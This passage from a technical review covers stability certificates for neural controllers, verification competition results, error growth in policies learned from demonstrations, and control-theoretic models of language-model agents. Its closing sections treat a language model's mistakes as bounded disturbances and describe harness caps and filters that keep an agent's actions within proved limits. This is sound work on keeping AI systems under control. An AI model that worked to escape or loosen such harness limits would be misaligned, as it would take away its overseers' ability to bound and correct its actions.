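At the target state, V is zero and stays zero, so D is zero. Close to the target, D is tiny, and any slack in the bounds makes the result negative. In the example above, the box from −0.001 to 0.003 gives a lower bound of −0.0012. Shrinking the box brings the bound closer to zero, but the bound stays negative as long as the target is in the box's interior.

One solution is to accept a small shortfall. In a code example, Li and colleagues (2026) allow D to be as low as −0.000001 with κ = 0.1. V may then rise slightly near the target, so the proof shows only that V eventually falls to about 0.00001, the shortfall divided by κ. Another is to leave out a small set around the target, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli do. They note that this can give practical stability but doesn't show that the state converges to the target itself.

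In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) prove the decrease condition only where V is between a small number c₁ and a larger number c₂. Every trajectory that starts with V below c₂ then enters the set where V is at most c₁ in finite time and never leaves it. In their examples with two and four state variables, this set, which the proof omits, made up less than 0.1 percent of the certified region. A separate analysis of the linearised loop can often prove that trajectories starting very close to the target converge to it, but the region it covers must contain the whole omitted set.

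The target must also be an equilibrium of the closed loop, which is easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues (2025) tested controllers released with an earlier method. One was meant to hold a frictionless mass still at the origin, which requires zero force, but it applied a force of 0.3733 there. Checks that omit a small set around the target would miss this error. Li and colleagues' own controllers subtract the network's output at the target and add the action the plant needs there, so the error can't occur.

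### Training a controller that can pass

A controller that works well in practice may still have no proof of stability. Li and colleagues (2025) trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart. When they used only the first of their method's two training stages, every run produced a controller that passed their simulation test, but none passed formal verification. When they used both stages, every run produced a controller that passed verification.

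Their first stage uses a theorem that Vladimir Zubov proved in the middle of the twentieth century. An ordinary Lyapunov function may show only part of the region of attraction, whereas Zubov's function W shows all of it. W is zero at the target, rises towards 1 at the edge of the region, and satisfies

W' = −Ψ(x) (1 − W(x))

along every trajectory, where Ψ is positive away from the target. For the system x' = −x + x³, the function W = x² works with Ψ = 2x², because W' = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²). W reaches 1 at x = 1 and x = −1, so the region of attraction is exactly the interval between them.

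For a larger system nobody knows W in advance, so a network learns to approximate it. The method trains on states inside the current estimate of the region and on states where the network's output is close to 1. Random sampling would rarely find states inside the region, since the cart-pole's final region filled less than 1 percent of the training box. The box grows during training to include every state that successful trajectories pass through.

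The second stage, called counterexample-guided training, searches for states that violate the decrease condition and corrects the violations with further training. It needs a good starting point. When used alone on the cart-pole, it never produced a controller that passed any test. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train their network to imitate a standard linear controller, because training from random weights often fails.

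Certified training makes the verifier's lower bound part of the training objective. The bound comes from ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so training can adjust the weights to raise it. Li and colleagues (2026) report that, for a drone moving in a vertical plane, this produced a controller five times faster to verify than one from counterexample-guided training.

### Certified systems and their sizes

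The annual VNN-COMP competition is the largest public comparison of verification programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs, with α,β-CROWN in first place. One benchmark has 80 questions about a Lyapunov function for the same type of planar drone. The table compares these results with those of the two studies that trained their own controllers.

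| Source | Plant | State variables | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum; car following a circle | 2 | Decrease proved outside a small set around the target | 1 to 6 minutes on average, including training |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Four systems, including a pendulum | 2 | Convergence to a small set around the target proved | 3 to 4 seconds |
| | Cart-pole | 4 | Same | 21 hours |
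| | Planar drone | 6 | Proof that trajectories never leave one set | 58 hours |
| | Two other aircraft models | 6 | No proof; search found no counterexample | – |
| | Drone in three dimensions | 12 | No proof; over a million simulated runs converged | – |
| Ladner and colleagues | Network that imitates the planar drone | 6 | 68 conditions proved, 12 refuted | About half a minute allowed for each |

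The networks are tiny. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's controllers have 177 parameters, and their neural Lyapunov functions have between 321 and 342. The competition lists the network in its Lyapunov benchmark at 275 parameters.

On the pendulum, Ledesma Martin and Pauli's bi-Lipschitz Lyapunov function certified a region with an average area of 132 rad²/s inside a training box of 576 rad²/s. They then checked successive rings around the box without retraining, which raised the average to 821. A quadratic function reached only 324. For the car, the quadratic function did better, with 56 against 24, so the extra work of using a neural Lyapunov function does not always yield a larger certified region.

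With μ fixed at 0.5, raising the gain limit ν from 1 to 16 reduced the pendulum's certified area from 1,511 to 232, with one training run at each value. A level set of V contains one disc and fits inside another whose radius is ν/μ times as large. A small ratio therefore keeps the set nearly round, and a round set fits well inside a square box. But too tight a limit could prevent V from matching the shape of the true region.

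These are favourable test cases. The pendulum's motor can produce about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also approximated the equations of motion in steps of 0.05 seconds, and their proof concerns that approximation. Li and colleagues (2025) worked in continuous time and included a pendulum whose motor is only 2 percent stronger than it needs to be. Certifying that pendulum also took about four seconds, and the certified region had an average area of 1,169, compared with 2,946 for a strong motor.

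The run times rise steeply with the number of state variables. In Li and colleagues (2025), the run time rose from 4 seconds with two variables to 21 hours with four, a factor of nearly 20,000. If two more variables multiplied the time by the same factor, a full proof for the planar drone would take almost fifty years. This is a crude extrapolation from different plants, but it suggests why they proved the decrease condition only in an extremely thin band around one level set of V. This weaker result guarantees that trajectories can't cross the band outwards, but not that they approach the target.

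The competition's drone also has six state variables, and two programs answered all 80 questions. The task was easier because the plant is a small ReLU network that imitates the drone, so the graph contains no sines or cosines and needs no gradients, and because each question covers only a ring between two levels of V. One of the two programs, Vibecheck, came second overall. Two researchers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. No other program proved any of the conditions, although two others found some of the counterexamples.

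The software has improved quickly. On the systems with two variables, α,β-CROWN took about 4 seconds, while dReal, an older general-purpose solver, took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of α,β-CROWN report that discarding parts of boxes that no longer need checking cut the running time for neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

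A proof by computer is only as reliable as the program that produces it. In the 2026 competition's regular track, the organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Their long-term goal is for every program to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

### Certifying a loop under disturbances

The certificates above assume that nothing disturbs the loop. To cover disturbances, the verifier can treat them as extra inputs. Let the next state be g(x, w), where w is the disturbance, and choose a function ψ(w) that measures its strength. Li and colleagues (2026) give the condition

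V( g(x, w) ) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) + ψ(w)

for every state with V(x) ≤ ρ and every permitted disturbance, together with the requirement that the next state lie in the box. This is an ISS-Lyapunov inequality restricted to a region. If ψ(w) never exceeds v, and v is at most κρ, the state never leaves the region, because V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ after each step. An ISS bound then follows as before, and in the long run it limits V to v/κ.

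For the backlog loop e(t+1) = 0.8 e(t) + d(t), the earlier calculation with V = e² gave κ = 0.2 and ψ = 5d². To keep the excess within 500 jobs, the team needs ρ = 250,000 and therefore 5d² ≤ 50,000. The certificate holds for disturbances of up to 100 jobs a minute, which is the true limit for this loop.

α,β-CROWN can check the inequality over a box of states and disturbances together, but two disturbances turn a problem with two variables into one with four. The tutorial gives the conditions without certifying a particular system. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, the 2025 paper whose definition of incremental ISS appeared earlier, trains a neural certificate on data sampled from a system without known equations.

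Proving an inequality for the states between samples requires an assumption, usually a limit on how fast the function can change. Suppose that D is at least 0.1 at every sample and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 50. D is then non-negative everywhere if no state is more than 0.002 from a sample. With two state variables that each range from −1 to 1, this takes 250,000 samples, and with six it takes about 16 million billion. The proof also needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but if the plant is unknown, the data can give only a lower bound.

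For a loop that follows a moving path, the designer wants trajectories to approach each other. Li and colleagues (2026) express this as an inequality in the state and a small displacement from it. If every step shrinks the displacement by at least a fixed proportion, in a suitable measure of distance, the loop is contracting. This check doubles the number of variables, so checking contraction for a system with two state variables is about as hard as checking ordinary stability for a system with four.

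### Learning a dissipativity condition

A Lyapunov proof applies to one plant with one controller, so retraining the controller requires a new proof. Dissipativity lets us analyze the plant separately from the controller, because the inequality V' ≤ s(u, y), where V is the storage function and s is the supply rate, doesn't involve the controller. Any controller that keeps s negative away from the target then makes V decrease there.

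For the backlog with impatient clients, whose output is the error e, the storage V = e²/2 changes at the rate 0.1e² + eu. The inequality therefore holds with

s(u, e) = 0.1e² + eu + u²

For a given e, the supply s is smallest at u = −0.5e, where it equals −0.15e², so the designer can read a stabilising controller directly from the supply function. The same function certifies every controller u = −ke with k between 0.113 and 0.887, even if k varies over time. The loop is stable for every k above 0.1, but the u² term prevents the function from certifying large values of k. Without that term, s would have no minimum and would not identify a particular controller.

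*Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, the 2025 paper mentioned in the discussion of passivity, extends this idea to plants for which nobody can guess V and s. It represents both as neural networks, learns them together, and derives the controller from the learned supply function. Its shape also determines which cost functions the controller keeps low.

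Training makes the inequality more likely to hold but doesn't prove that it does. Proving it requires the same kind of check as a Lyapunov condition, over every combination of state and input, so the designer still needs the plant's equations or a reliable bound on its behaviour. Each control input adds a variable to the check. However, the plant has to be checked only once, so a team that replaces its controller every month would then check only that each new controller keeps s negative.

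### Language models and missing equations

A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, has more than five million times as many as Ledesma Martin and Pauli's controller. Whether verification is possible also depends on the range of inputs the proof must cover. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 questions about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, but each question concerned small changes to a single image. A stability proof has to cover every state in a region. Dividing each state variable into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two variables and a trillion for twelve. A language model's state would have many more variables, because its context contains thousands of words.

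Language models are even harder to verify because they are transformers, networks in which the parts of an input affect one another through products and exponentials. The competition includes two transformers that classify images. Their designers gave them only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters because larger ones are so hard to verify. In another benchmark, a language model converts sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and separate networks with about 4,000 parameters classify those lists. The proof covers only the classifiers, not the language model.

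Faster programs and training methods that produce simpler networks can reduce the computation needed, but a designer who doesn't know the plant's equations, f, can't write down D, because D contains f. This is as true for a controller with 177 parameters as for a language model.

A learned model of the plant can replace f, as it does in the competition's drone benchmark, but the proof then applies only to the learned model. To extend it to the real plant, the designer has to bound the model's error and treat that error as a disturbance. If a network predicts the next backlog to within 40 jobs, the loop that tolerates disturbances of 100 jobs a minute can tolerate only 60 from other sources. The bound of 40 must hold throughout the certified region, including at backlogs the queue has never reached.

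When the equations are known, the size of the model may not matter. Suppose a language model manages the original backlog, and the harness lets it depart from the rule with K = 0.3 by at most one worker. One worker clears 100 jobs a minute, so the model can disturb the loop by at most 100 jobs a minute. If the readings are correct and no surges arrive, an excess that starts within 500 jobs stays within 500, whatever the model does and however many parameters it has. A reading error of 100 jobs disturbs the loop by 30 jobs a minute, so the harness would have to limit the departure to 0.7 workers to keep the same bound.

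This works because the queue follows a simple equation and the harness can express the model's decision as a number. Nobody has such an equation for an agent that edits a company's code, writes to its staff and acts on their replies, so a faster verifier would not make a proof possible.

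## Compounding error in policies learned from demonstrations

Many neural controllers for robots learn by behaviour cloning. An expert, either a person or an existing controller, performs the task many times, and training adjusts a network until its actions match the recorded ones. The trained network is a policy, a rule for choosing actions from observations. The designers often have no equations for the environment, so they can't prove that the feedback loop is stable. They may still know that the environment settles down both by itself and under the expert's control, but this doesn't guarantee that a close copy of the expert is safe.

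Even a close copy of the expert makes small errors. An error takes the system slightly off the recorded paths, where the copy has seen fewer examples and may make a larger error. This growth is called compounding error. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that it can be exponential in the number of steps in the task, called the horizon. Their result covers smooth, deterministic copies in environments that are exponentially incrementally ISS both on their own and under the expert's control.

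### Stable with the expert, unstable with the copy

Let the training error be the difference between the copy's actions and the expert's in the states that the expert visits, added up over the task. The execution error is the extra cost when the copy itself runs the task. If the loop with the copy is exponentially incrementally ISS with constants C and ρ, and the copy has Lipschitz constant L, then Simchowitz and colleagues show that

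execution error ≤ C (2 + L) / (1 − ρ) × training error

for any cost that changes no faster than the state and action do. With C = 1, ρ = 0.8 and L = 1 the factor is 15, however long the task.

This bound requires the loop to be stable with the copy in it, which stability with the expert doesn't guarantee. For example, in the queue where half of any excess leaves each minute, an expert who orders 0.8 extra workers per 100 excess jobs keeps the loop stable. If the queue is exactly on target in every recording, a copy that removes 1.2 workers per 100 excess jobs matches the recordings perfectly, but under this copy an excess grows by 4 percent a minute.

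Earlier guarantees for continuous actions also used incremental stability, but each had a requirement that ordinary behaviour cloning does not meet. Some required a way to check whether a candidate policy was stable, or data on how the expert's action changes with the state. Others required further access to the expert, or an extra controller to keep the system near each planned path.

### Two systems with the same recordings

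In the queue, a cautious learner could simply never change the number of workers. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a pair of systems in which no smooth policy is both faithful to the recordings and safe. Setting their parameter to 0.4 gives System A,

x₁(t+1) = 1.4 x₁(t) + 0.6 x₂(t) + u₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = −0.6 x₁(t) + 0.2 x₂(t) + u₂(t)

and System B,

x₁(t+1) = −0.9 x₁(t) + 0.6 x₂(t) + u₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.2 x₂(t) + u₂(t)

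Without actions, both systems return to zero, since their spectral radii are 0.8 and 0.9. Expert A chooses u₁ = −1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0.6x₁. Expert B chooses u₁ = 0.9x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0. Each system is very stable under its own expert, with x₁(t+1) = 0 and x₂(t+1) = 0.2x₂(t). Under the other system's expert, the size of x₁ grows by a factor of 2.3 at every step.

If every recording starts with x₁ = 0, then x₁ stays at zero, both experts choose u₁ = −0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0, and the recordings are identical. They contain no information about how the expert would react to a non-zero x₁. A learner that matches them with a linear rule has to choose some number a in

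u₁ = a x₁ − 0.6 x₂

This rule multiplies x₁ by 1.4 + a in System A and by a − 0.9 in System B. To keep errors from growing, a must lie between −2.4 and −0.4 in System A, but between −0.1 and 1.9 in System B. With the best compromise, a = −0.25, errors grow by 15 percent a step in both systems, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

Applying no control is safe in both systems, but it doesn't imitate either expert. In System A, a positive x₁ pushes x₂ down, and a negative x₂ pulls x₁ back. The expert cancels this pull with the term −0.6x₂ and corrects x₁ directly instead. The learner's recordings include the cancellation but not the correction.

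The full proof also needs a source of initial errors. Half of the recordings start in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate from finitely many examples. The expert's action moves the system to exactly zero, while the copy's leaves x₁ slightly off. If ε is the training error that a good algorithm can reach from the available recordings, then every algorithm that returns a "simple" policy has, on some system in the family, an execution error of at least a constant times

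min( 1.05^H ε, 1/(ML²) )

where H is the horizon, L is the policy's Lipschitz constant, and M limits how sharply it may curve. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 131. If ε falls with the square root of the number of recordings, offsetting another 100 steps takes about 17,000 times as many recordings.

A policy is simple here if it is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same randomness in every state. The theorem applies however the algorithm uses the demonstrations, even if it is also given the cost function. But the theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how common such systems are. It also assumes that the environment is unknown. An algorithm given the environment's equations could reject policies that destabilise the loop.

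The worst case is more severe if the environment may be unstable by itself. Errors can then double at every step, and no policy learned only from the expert's recordings avoids this, even one that remembers the whole history. The proof uses more state variables for longer tasks, at least 43 for 100 steps.

### Random actions against learned policies

Simchowitz and colleagues trained several policies on a system from their proof and measured how far the state moved in the direction that the expert keeps at zero. With ordinary behaviour cloning, this error grew rapidly over the run. The error was smaller with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action through repeated refinement, and smaller still when that policy executed its actions in chunks of four or eight without observing the state in between.

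Random actions and no actions at all both produced larger errors at first, but these errors stopped growing, and over time both did better than every learned policy. The comparison covers only one direction of movement in a system built to be difficult, and a random policy would be useless for an actual task. Still, it shows that the growth comes from the learned policies' reactions to errors that the environment would otherwise damp.

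During behaviour cloning, the error on held-out recordings fell while the execution error rose, so a team that chose its final network by held-out error could choose one of the worst at execution.

### Policies that are not simple

Simchowitz and colleagues use an even smaller system to explain how a policy can avoid their bound. Let x(t+1) = 1.2 s x(t) + u(t), where s is either 1 or −1 and the learner doesn't know which. Unlike Systems A and B, this system is unstable without control. A smooth rule is nearly linear close to zero, so u is roughly kx. The error is then multiplied at each step by roughly k + 1.2 or k − 1.2, depending on s, and at least one of these has an absolute value of 1.2 or more.

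A policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x brings the state to zero within two steps, because one of the two actions must be correct. A policy with memory can work out s from a single step and then always choose correctly. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss also helps, since each toss brings the state to zero with probability one half and otherwise multiplies it by 2.4. After ten steps, the chance of a non-zero error is only 1 in 1,024, but that error would be about 6,300 times its original size. A deterministic policy can get a similar effect by switching sign across ever narrower bands around zero, which makes it extremely non-smooth.

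These tricks suit a system with one unknown sign, but they show why a diffusion policy, whose randomness can vary with the state, might imitate even a deterministic expert better than a deterministic network does.

### Action chunking

Chunking is a more general remedy for environments that are stable by themselves. Suppose a learner in System A has modelled it as System B and copied Expert B. If it acts on every new reading, it multiplies x₁ by 2.3 at each step. If it instead uses its wrong model to plan 20 actions and carries them all out before taking another reading, the first action still raises x₁ from 1 to 2.3. But the model then predicts that the error is gone, so the remaining 19 actions are zero and System A settles by itself. x₁ is 0.38 at the end of the chunk and 0.008 after five chunks. With chunks of 14 or fewer actions, the error still grows.

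Zhang and colleagues, whose 2025 paper on behaviour cloning supplied the exponential form of incremental ISS, prove a general version. The environment must be exponentially incrementally ISS by itself, and the policy must stabilise the learner's own model, which need not resemble the real environment. If the chunks are long enough, the sum over all steps of the squared distance from the expert's path, capped at each step, is at most a constant times the squared training error, and that constant doesn't depend on the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of constants such as C and L.

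The policy has to execute the chunks, because predicting 20 actions and using only the first restores feedback at every step. In a simulated task of hanging a tool on a stand, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, while the number of predicted actions mattered much less. In that task, the robot's low-level position controller stabilized the environment the policy acted on. Chunking failed badly on a simulated running robot without such a controller.

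Two studies from August 2026 question whether this mechanism explains why chunking succeeds in practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal et al., 2026) points out that human demonstrators pause and follow plans that the recordings don't show. A policy that sees only the last two camera frames can't tell how long it has been pausing. On four simulated tasks, policies trained on human demonstrations did best with chunks of intermediate length, but when the demonstrator's actions depended only on what the policy could see, executing one action at a time did best.

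Zeng and colleagues did find that compounding error played a role when data were scarce. On a furniture-assembly task with 100 demonstrations, chunks of four actions did best even with the simpler demonstrator. With 200 or more, extra data had little effect on the best chunk length, and three rounds of expert corrections also had little effect. These results conflict with Zhang and colleagues' tool-hanging result, which also used an expert that saw the full state and kept no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment had too little data, or that keeping only the successful runs of an expert that succeeded about 70 percent of the time changed what the recordings represented.

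In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an older observation. On 90 simulated tasks, ordinary policies succeeded 68.9 percent of the time, chunked policies 89.2 percent and these delayed policies 94 percent. Unlike the backlog agent with late readings, the delayed policies learn to predict the expert's present action from the old observation, made when less error had accumulated. On the tool-hanging task, however, chunked policies succeeded 75.2 percent of the time and policies with a fixed delay only 51.6 percent. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised the delayed policies' success rate to 71.8 percent, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to an effect like averaging over several models.

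The theory also gives action chunking a weaker guarantee, which assumes that the environment doesn't amplify differences in the state or action, but not that it makes old differences fade. Over H steps, the error can then grow by a factor of order 2^H when the policy chooses one action at a time, while chunks of k actions reduce this to (k+1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and chunks of ten, the factor is still 11^10, or about 26 billion. A guarantee that doesn't grow with the horizon therefore depends on old differences fading.

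### Recording how the expert recovers

Better recordings can remove the ambiguity between Systems A and B. If a disturbance moves x₁ away from zero during a demonstration, the expert's next action shows whether its reaction is −1.4x₁ or 0.9x₁. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread smoothly enough in every direction, the policies are smooth and the expert stabilises the loop.

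Zhang and colleagues create some of this variation by adding random noise to the expert's actions in half of the demonstrations. They record the action the expert intended rather than the noisy one the robot carried out. For smooth systems and policies and sufficiently small noise, their bound on the squared error grows only linearly with the horizon. The environment does not have to be stable by itself, as long as the expert stabilises it. The noise also does not have to move the system in every direction, because it moves the state most in the directions where action errors would do the most damage.

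The other half of the recordings must stay free of noise. Noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear system, so training on noisy runs alone can leave an error that more data won't remove. In tests on the running robot, using the noisy actions as training targets was catastrophic, while using the intended ones improved performance. This simple method matched DAgger, in which the learner runs the task, the expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches, and the learner is retrained on the enlarged data set. But adding noise may be impractical for delicate work, and DAgger requires an expert who remains available. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that DAgger performed best in all of its tasks, which involved incomplete observations.

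### Why discrete actions differ

A language model chooses among a finite set of tokens, so it can match an expert's action exactly. Let ε now be the chance that the copy's action differs from the expert's in a state that the expert visits. Until the first difference, the two runs are the same. Over H steps, the chance of any difference is at most Hε, and a difference can cost at most the total reward R. The expected loss is therefore at most

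R H ε

With 100 steps, ε = 0.001 and one point available per step, the copy loses at most 10 of 100 points. Since R = H here, the bound grows with the square of the horizon. Instability can't increase the bound, which already assumes that one mistake ruins the entire task.

With continuous actions, the copy almost always differs from the expert, perhaps only in the fifth decimal place, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. Simchowitz and colleagues give a class of functions that a learner can approximate to within 1/n from n examples, although its chance of matching a new value exactly is zero.

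For discrete actions, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, remove the horizon from the bound altogether. They train with log-loss, the usual loss for language models, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. If the expert is deterministic and is one of N candidate policies, then with probability 1 − δ the loss after n demonstrations is at most

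8 R ln(2N/δ) / n

For a task worth one point in total, a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this is 0.014, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. The proof uses the fact that the probability of the copy and the expert ever disagreeing during a run is the same on the expert's runs as on the copy's, because the runs are identical until the first disagreement. Low error on the expert's runs therefore implies low error on the copy's own.

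The bound does not depend on the horizon only if N and R don't either. N stays fixed if the same network acts at every step, but R grows with the horizon if every step earns a reward. If the expert acts randomly, the loss generally falls only as 1/√n. The assumption that the candidates include the expert is the hardest to check. *To Distill or Decide?* suggests that violations of this assumption may be a more fundamental reason than a shortage of data why cloning errors grow with the horizon. But Foster and colleagues found no such growth for a simulated walking robot, even though its actions are continuous, so the exponential worst case does not always occur in practice.

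### Agents that write numbers as tokens

A language-model agent that requests 13 workers makes a discrete choice, so the theory for discrete actions fits it well. An agent that sets a heater to 13.4 kilowatts also writes tokens, but they represent a continuous quantity. If the expert would have chosen 13.4372 kilowatts, rounding to 13.4 introduces an error that more training data can't remove.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analyse this mixed case. For an expert with some randomness, the loss under log-loss training is at most of order

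H √( ln(N/δ) / n ) + H² q

where q is the average rounding error. Doubling the horizon at most quadruples the rounding term, which is far better than exponential growth. But the bound assumes that the environment itself makes the effects of wrong actions fade exponentially, and that a small change of state changes the probabilities of the agent's choices only slightly. A wrong first digit, such as 93 for 13, is a failure of prediction rather than rounding, so it belongs to the term with n.

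How quantities are turned into tokens also matters. Rounding to a fixed number of decimals keeps nearby values close. Some robot models instead learn their action tokens, and these may assign very different actions to two nearly equal values. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth expert in which such a scheme has a tiny average error on the expert's runs but loses a fixed share of the reward at every step.

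The exponential lower bound for stable environments applies only to simple policies. A language-model agent isn't one, because it reads a history of earlier actions and results, and its randomness depends on that history. In principle it could tell System A from System B after one informative step, although the theory doesn't guarantee that it will. The bound for unstable environments covers policies with memory if they learn only from the expert's recordings. Neither bound covers an agent that also trains by trial and error in its environment.

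The effect of the copy's errors depends heavily on the environment, as the two queues show. In the queue where half of any excess leaves each minute, rounding every order to a whole number of workers shifts the backlog by at most 45 jobs, however long the agent runs, if its orders otherwise match the expert's. In the queue where impatient clients resubmit jobs, the effect of a single rounding error grows by 10 percent a minute until a later order corrects it. Safety in this second queue depends on how the copy reacts to backlogs that may never have occurred in the expert's recordings.

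## Control-theoretic models of language-model agents

The stability proofs for small neural controllers and the theory of cloned policies leave out much of what a language-model agent does, such as reading text, changing tools and taking several seconds to answer. Two proposals from 2026 bring these activities into control theory. Du and Chan leave moment-to-moment control to a conventional controller with a stability proof, and treat the language model's mistakes as disturbances to it. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, by Ali Eslami and Jiangbo Yu, includes the agent's decisions in the system whose stability it analyses.

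### A slow supervisor above a fast controller

In the supervisor design that Du and Chan describe, mentioned earlier under passivity, the model only chooses parameters θ for a fast controller κ, such as its target, its gains or the mode it runs in. The controller then computes each action as

u(t) = κ( x(t); θ(tₖ) )

where tₖ is the time of the latest successful call to the model. In the driving system LanguageMPC, for example, a language model adjusts the settings of a conventional motion controller.

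Du and Chan match the model's weaknesses to known problems in control over unreliable networks. They treat the model's response time as a delay, a failed call as a dropout (like a lost packet), and writing a number in tokens as quantisation, or rounding. They treat a hallucination (a plausible but wrong output) as a bounded disturbance, because the controller accepts the wrong value and acts on it.

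These add up in the original backlog example, where impatient clients resubmit jobs. Suppose the fast rule with K = 0.3 corrects the backlog every minute, and the language model supplies only the base number of workers, which should be ten while 1,000 jobs arrive each minute. A lasting error of one worker then moves the backlog by 500 jobs, as in the small-gain calculation for this rule.

Now suppose arrivals grow by 5 jobs a minute every minute, so the ideal number of workers rises by 0.05 a minute. The harness calls the model every five minutes, and the model takes one minute to answer. Just before a new answer takes effect, the current setting is based on figures six minutes old, which makes it 0.3 workers too low. Rounding to whole workers adds an error of at most 0.5, and we assume misjudgement adds at most 0.2. The total error is at most one worker, so in the long run the backlog stays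 within 500 jobs of the target. If a call fails, the old setting stays for another five minutes, and the bound rises to 625 jobs.

In general, the model returns parameters θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal value and δ is the error. If L_κ is the controller's Lipschitz constant with respect to its parameters, the error changes the action by at most L_κ |δ|. If the loop with ideal parameters is input-to-state stable (ISS), the state of the loop with errors stays within a bound that grows with the size of the errors and the time between calls to the model. Du and Chan present this as "a design template, not a theorem", because each application has to supply its own assumptions.

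### When model errors are not ordinary disturbances

ISS lets a disturbance depend on the state in any way, as long as its size has a limit that doesn't depend on the state. A language model may break this condition, since its errors can grow as the state becomes less familiar. Suppose the error is at most one worker, plus one more for every 1,000 excess jobs. Each minute then multiplies the worst-case excess by 0.9 instead of 0.8, and the bound doubles from 500 jobs to 1,000. If the error instead grows by one worker for every 400 excess jobs, the multiplier is 1.05 and there is no bound. The template therefore also needs a small-gain condition, which for this queue is the earlier limit of one worker per 500 jobs.

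The template also limits the errors only in probability. It assumes that the chance of an error larger than ε is at most β(ε), for some function β. Suppose each call has a probability of 0.001 of exceeding the limit that the team used in its stability calculation. If the calls are independent, the chance that at least one call in 1,000 exceeds it is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

At one call every five minutes, 1,000 calls take about three and a half days.

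The system can recover from a single large error. If the model once sets the number of base workers to zero instead of ten, the excess reaches about 3,360 jobs before the next call, then takes another nine minutes to fall below 500. Repeated errors do more harm, and they are likely when successive calls share a context or a memory. If the calls are not independent and each has a 0.001 probability of a large error, the chance of at least one in 1,000 calls can be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 percent. At the lower extreme, either every call is right or all 1,000 are wrong. If all are wrong, the excess climbs towards 5,000 jobs and stays there.

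A limit in probability also does not guarantee a finite average. Du and Chan allow heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are rare but not rare enough to neglect. For example, if the chance of an error above ε workers is 1/ε for every ε above 1, the average error is infinite, and the template gives no limit on the average backlog.

They suggest two remedies. The first is for the harness to filter the model's settings, like the earlier cap of one worker on departures from the fixed rule. This guarantees the limit but also blocks the model when an unusual setting is right. The second, conformal prediction, uses past cases to calibrate how sure the model must be to act rather than defer to someone else. Its standard guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, which may not hold if the loop has drifted into an unfamiliar state.

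The third assumption, that the controller is Lipschitz in its parameters, holds easily if the model sets the base number of workers, because an error of one worker changes the order by one worker. It fails if the model sets K instead. The rule adds Ke/100 workers, so an error of 0.2 in K changes the order by 0.2 workers at an excess of 100 jobs and by 20 workers at an excess of 10,000. A finite L_κ therefore exists only if the excess is bounded, which the template was supposed to establish.

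For this queue, the harness can avoid the problem by keeping K well inside the range that the small-gain test has shown to be safe. Modes are harder to handle because their numbers are only labels, so the difference between mode 1 and mode 2 doesn't measure how wrong a choice is.

Du and Chan acknowledge that language models lack the boundedness and Lipschitz continuity that earlier analyses of learned controllers assume. The template requires a limit on the model's errors, but only the controller beneath the model has to be Lipschitz.

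### Switching between stable controllers

A supervisor that chooses only among stable controllers can still make the loop unstable. Let x₁ and x₂ be two errors. Controller A gives

x₁(t+1) = 2 x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = 0

and Controller B gives

x₁(t+1) = 0, x₂(t+1) = 2 x₁(t)

Either controller on its own removes every error within two steps. However, the error can grow if the agent always picks the controller that immediately clears the larger error. If x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0, the agent picks A, which clears x₂ and makes x₁ equal to 2. It then picks B, which clears x₁ and makes x₂ equal to 4. The error keeps doubling at every step. If the agent kept each controller for at least two steps, the error would disappear.

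Eslami and Yu study this kind of instability as part of a broader account of agency, which they define as authority to change the control system while it runs. They distinguish five levels. At the first, the agent follows a fixed rule. At the second it can adapt parameters and keep a memory, at the third it can switch tools or controllers, at the fourth it can rearrange its workflow, and at the fifth it can revise its own goals.

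Their Theorem 1 covers an agent that adapts parameters θ and switches between controllers. Each controller p needs a Lyapunov function V_p(x, θ) that lies between two fixed positive multiples of |x|². While θ is constant, V_p must decay exponentially at a rate of at least γ (V_p' ≤ −γV_p). Changes in θ may reduce this rate by at most L_θρ, where ρ is the maximum speed of adaptation and L_θ measures how sensitive V_p is to θ. At a switch, the new controller's Lyapunov function may be at most ν times the old one's.

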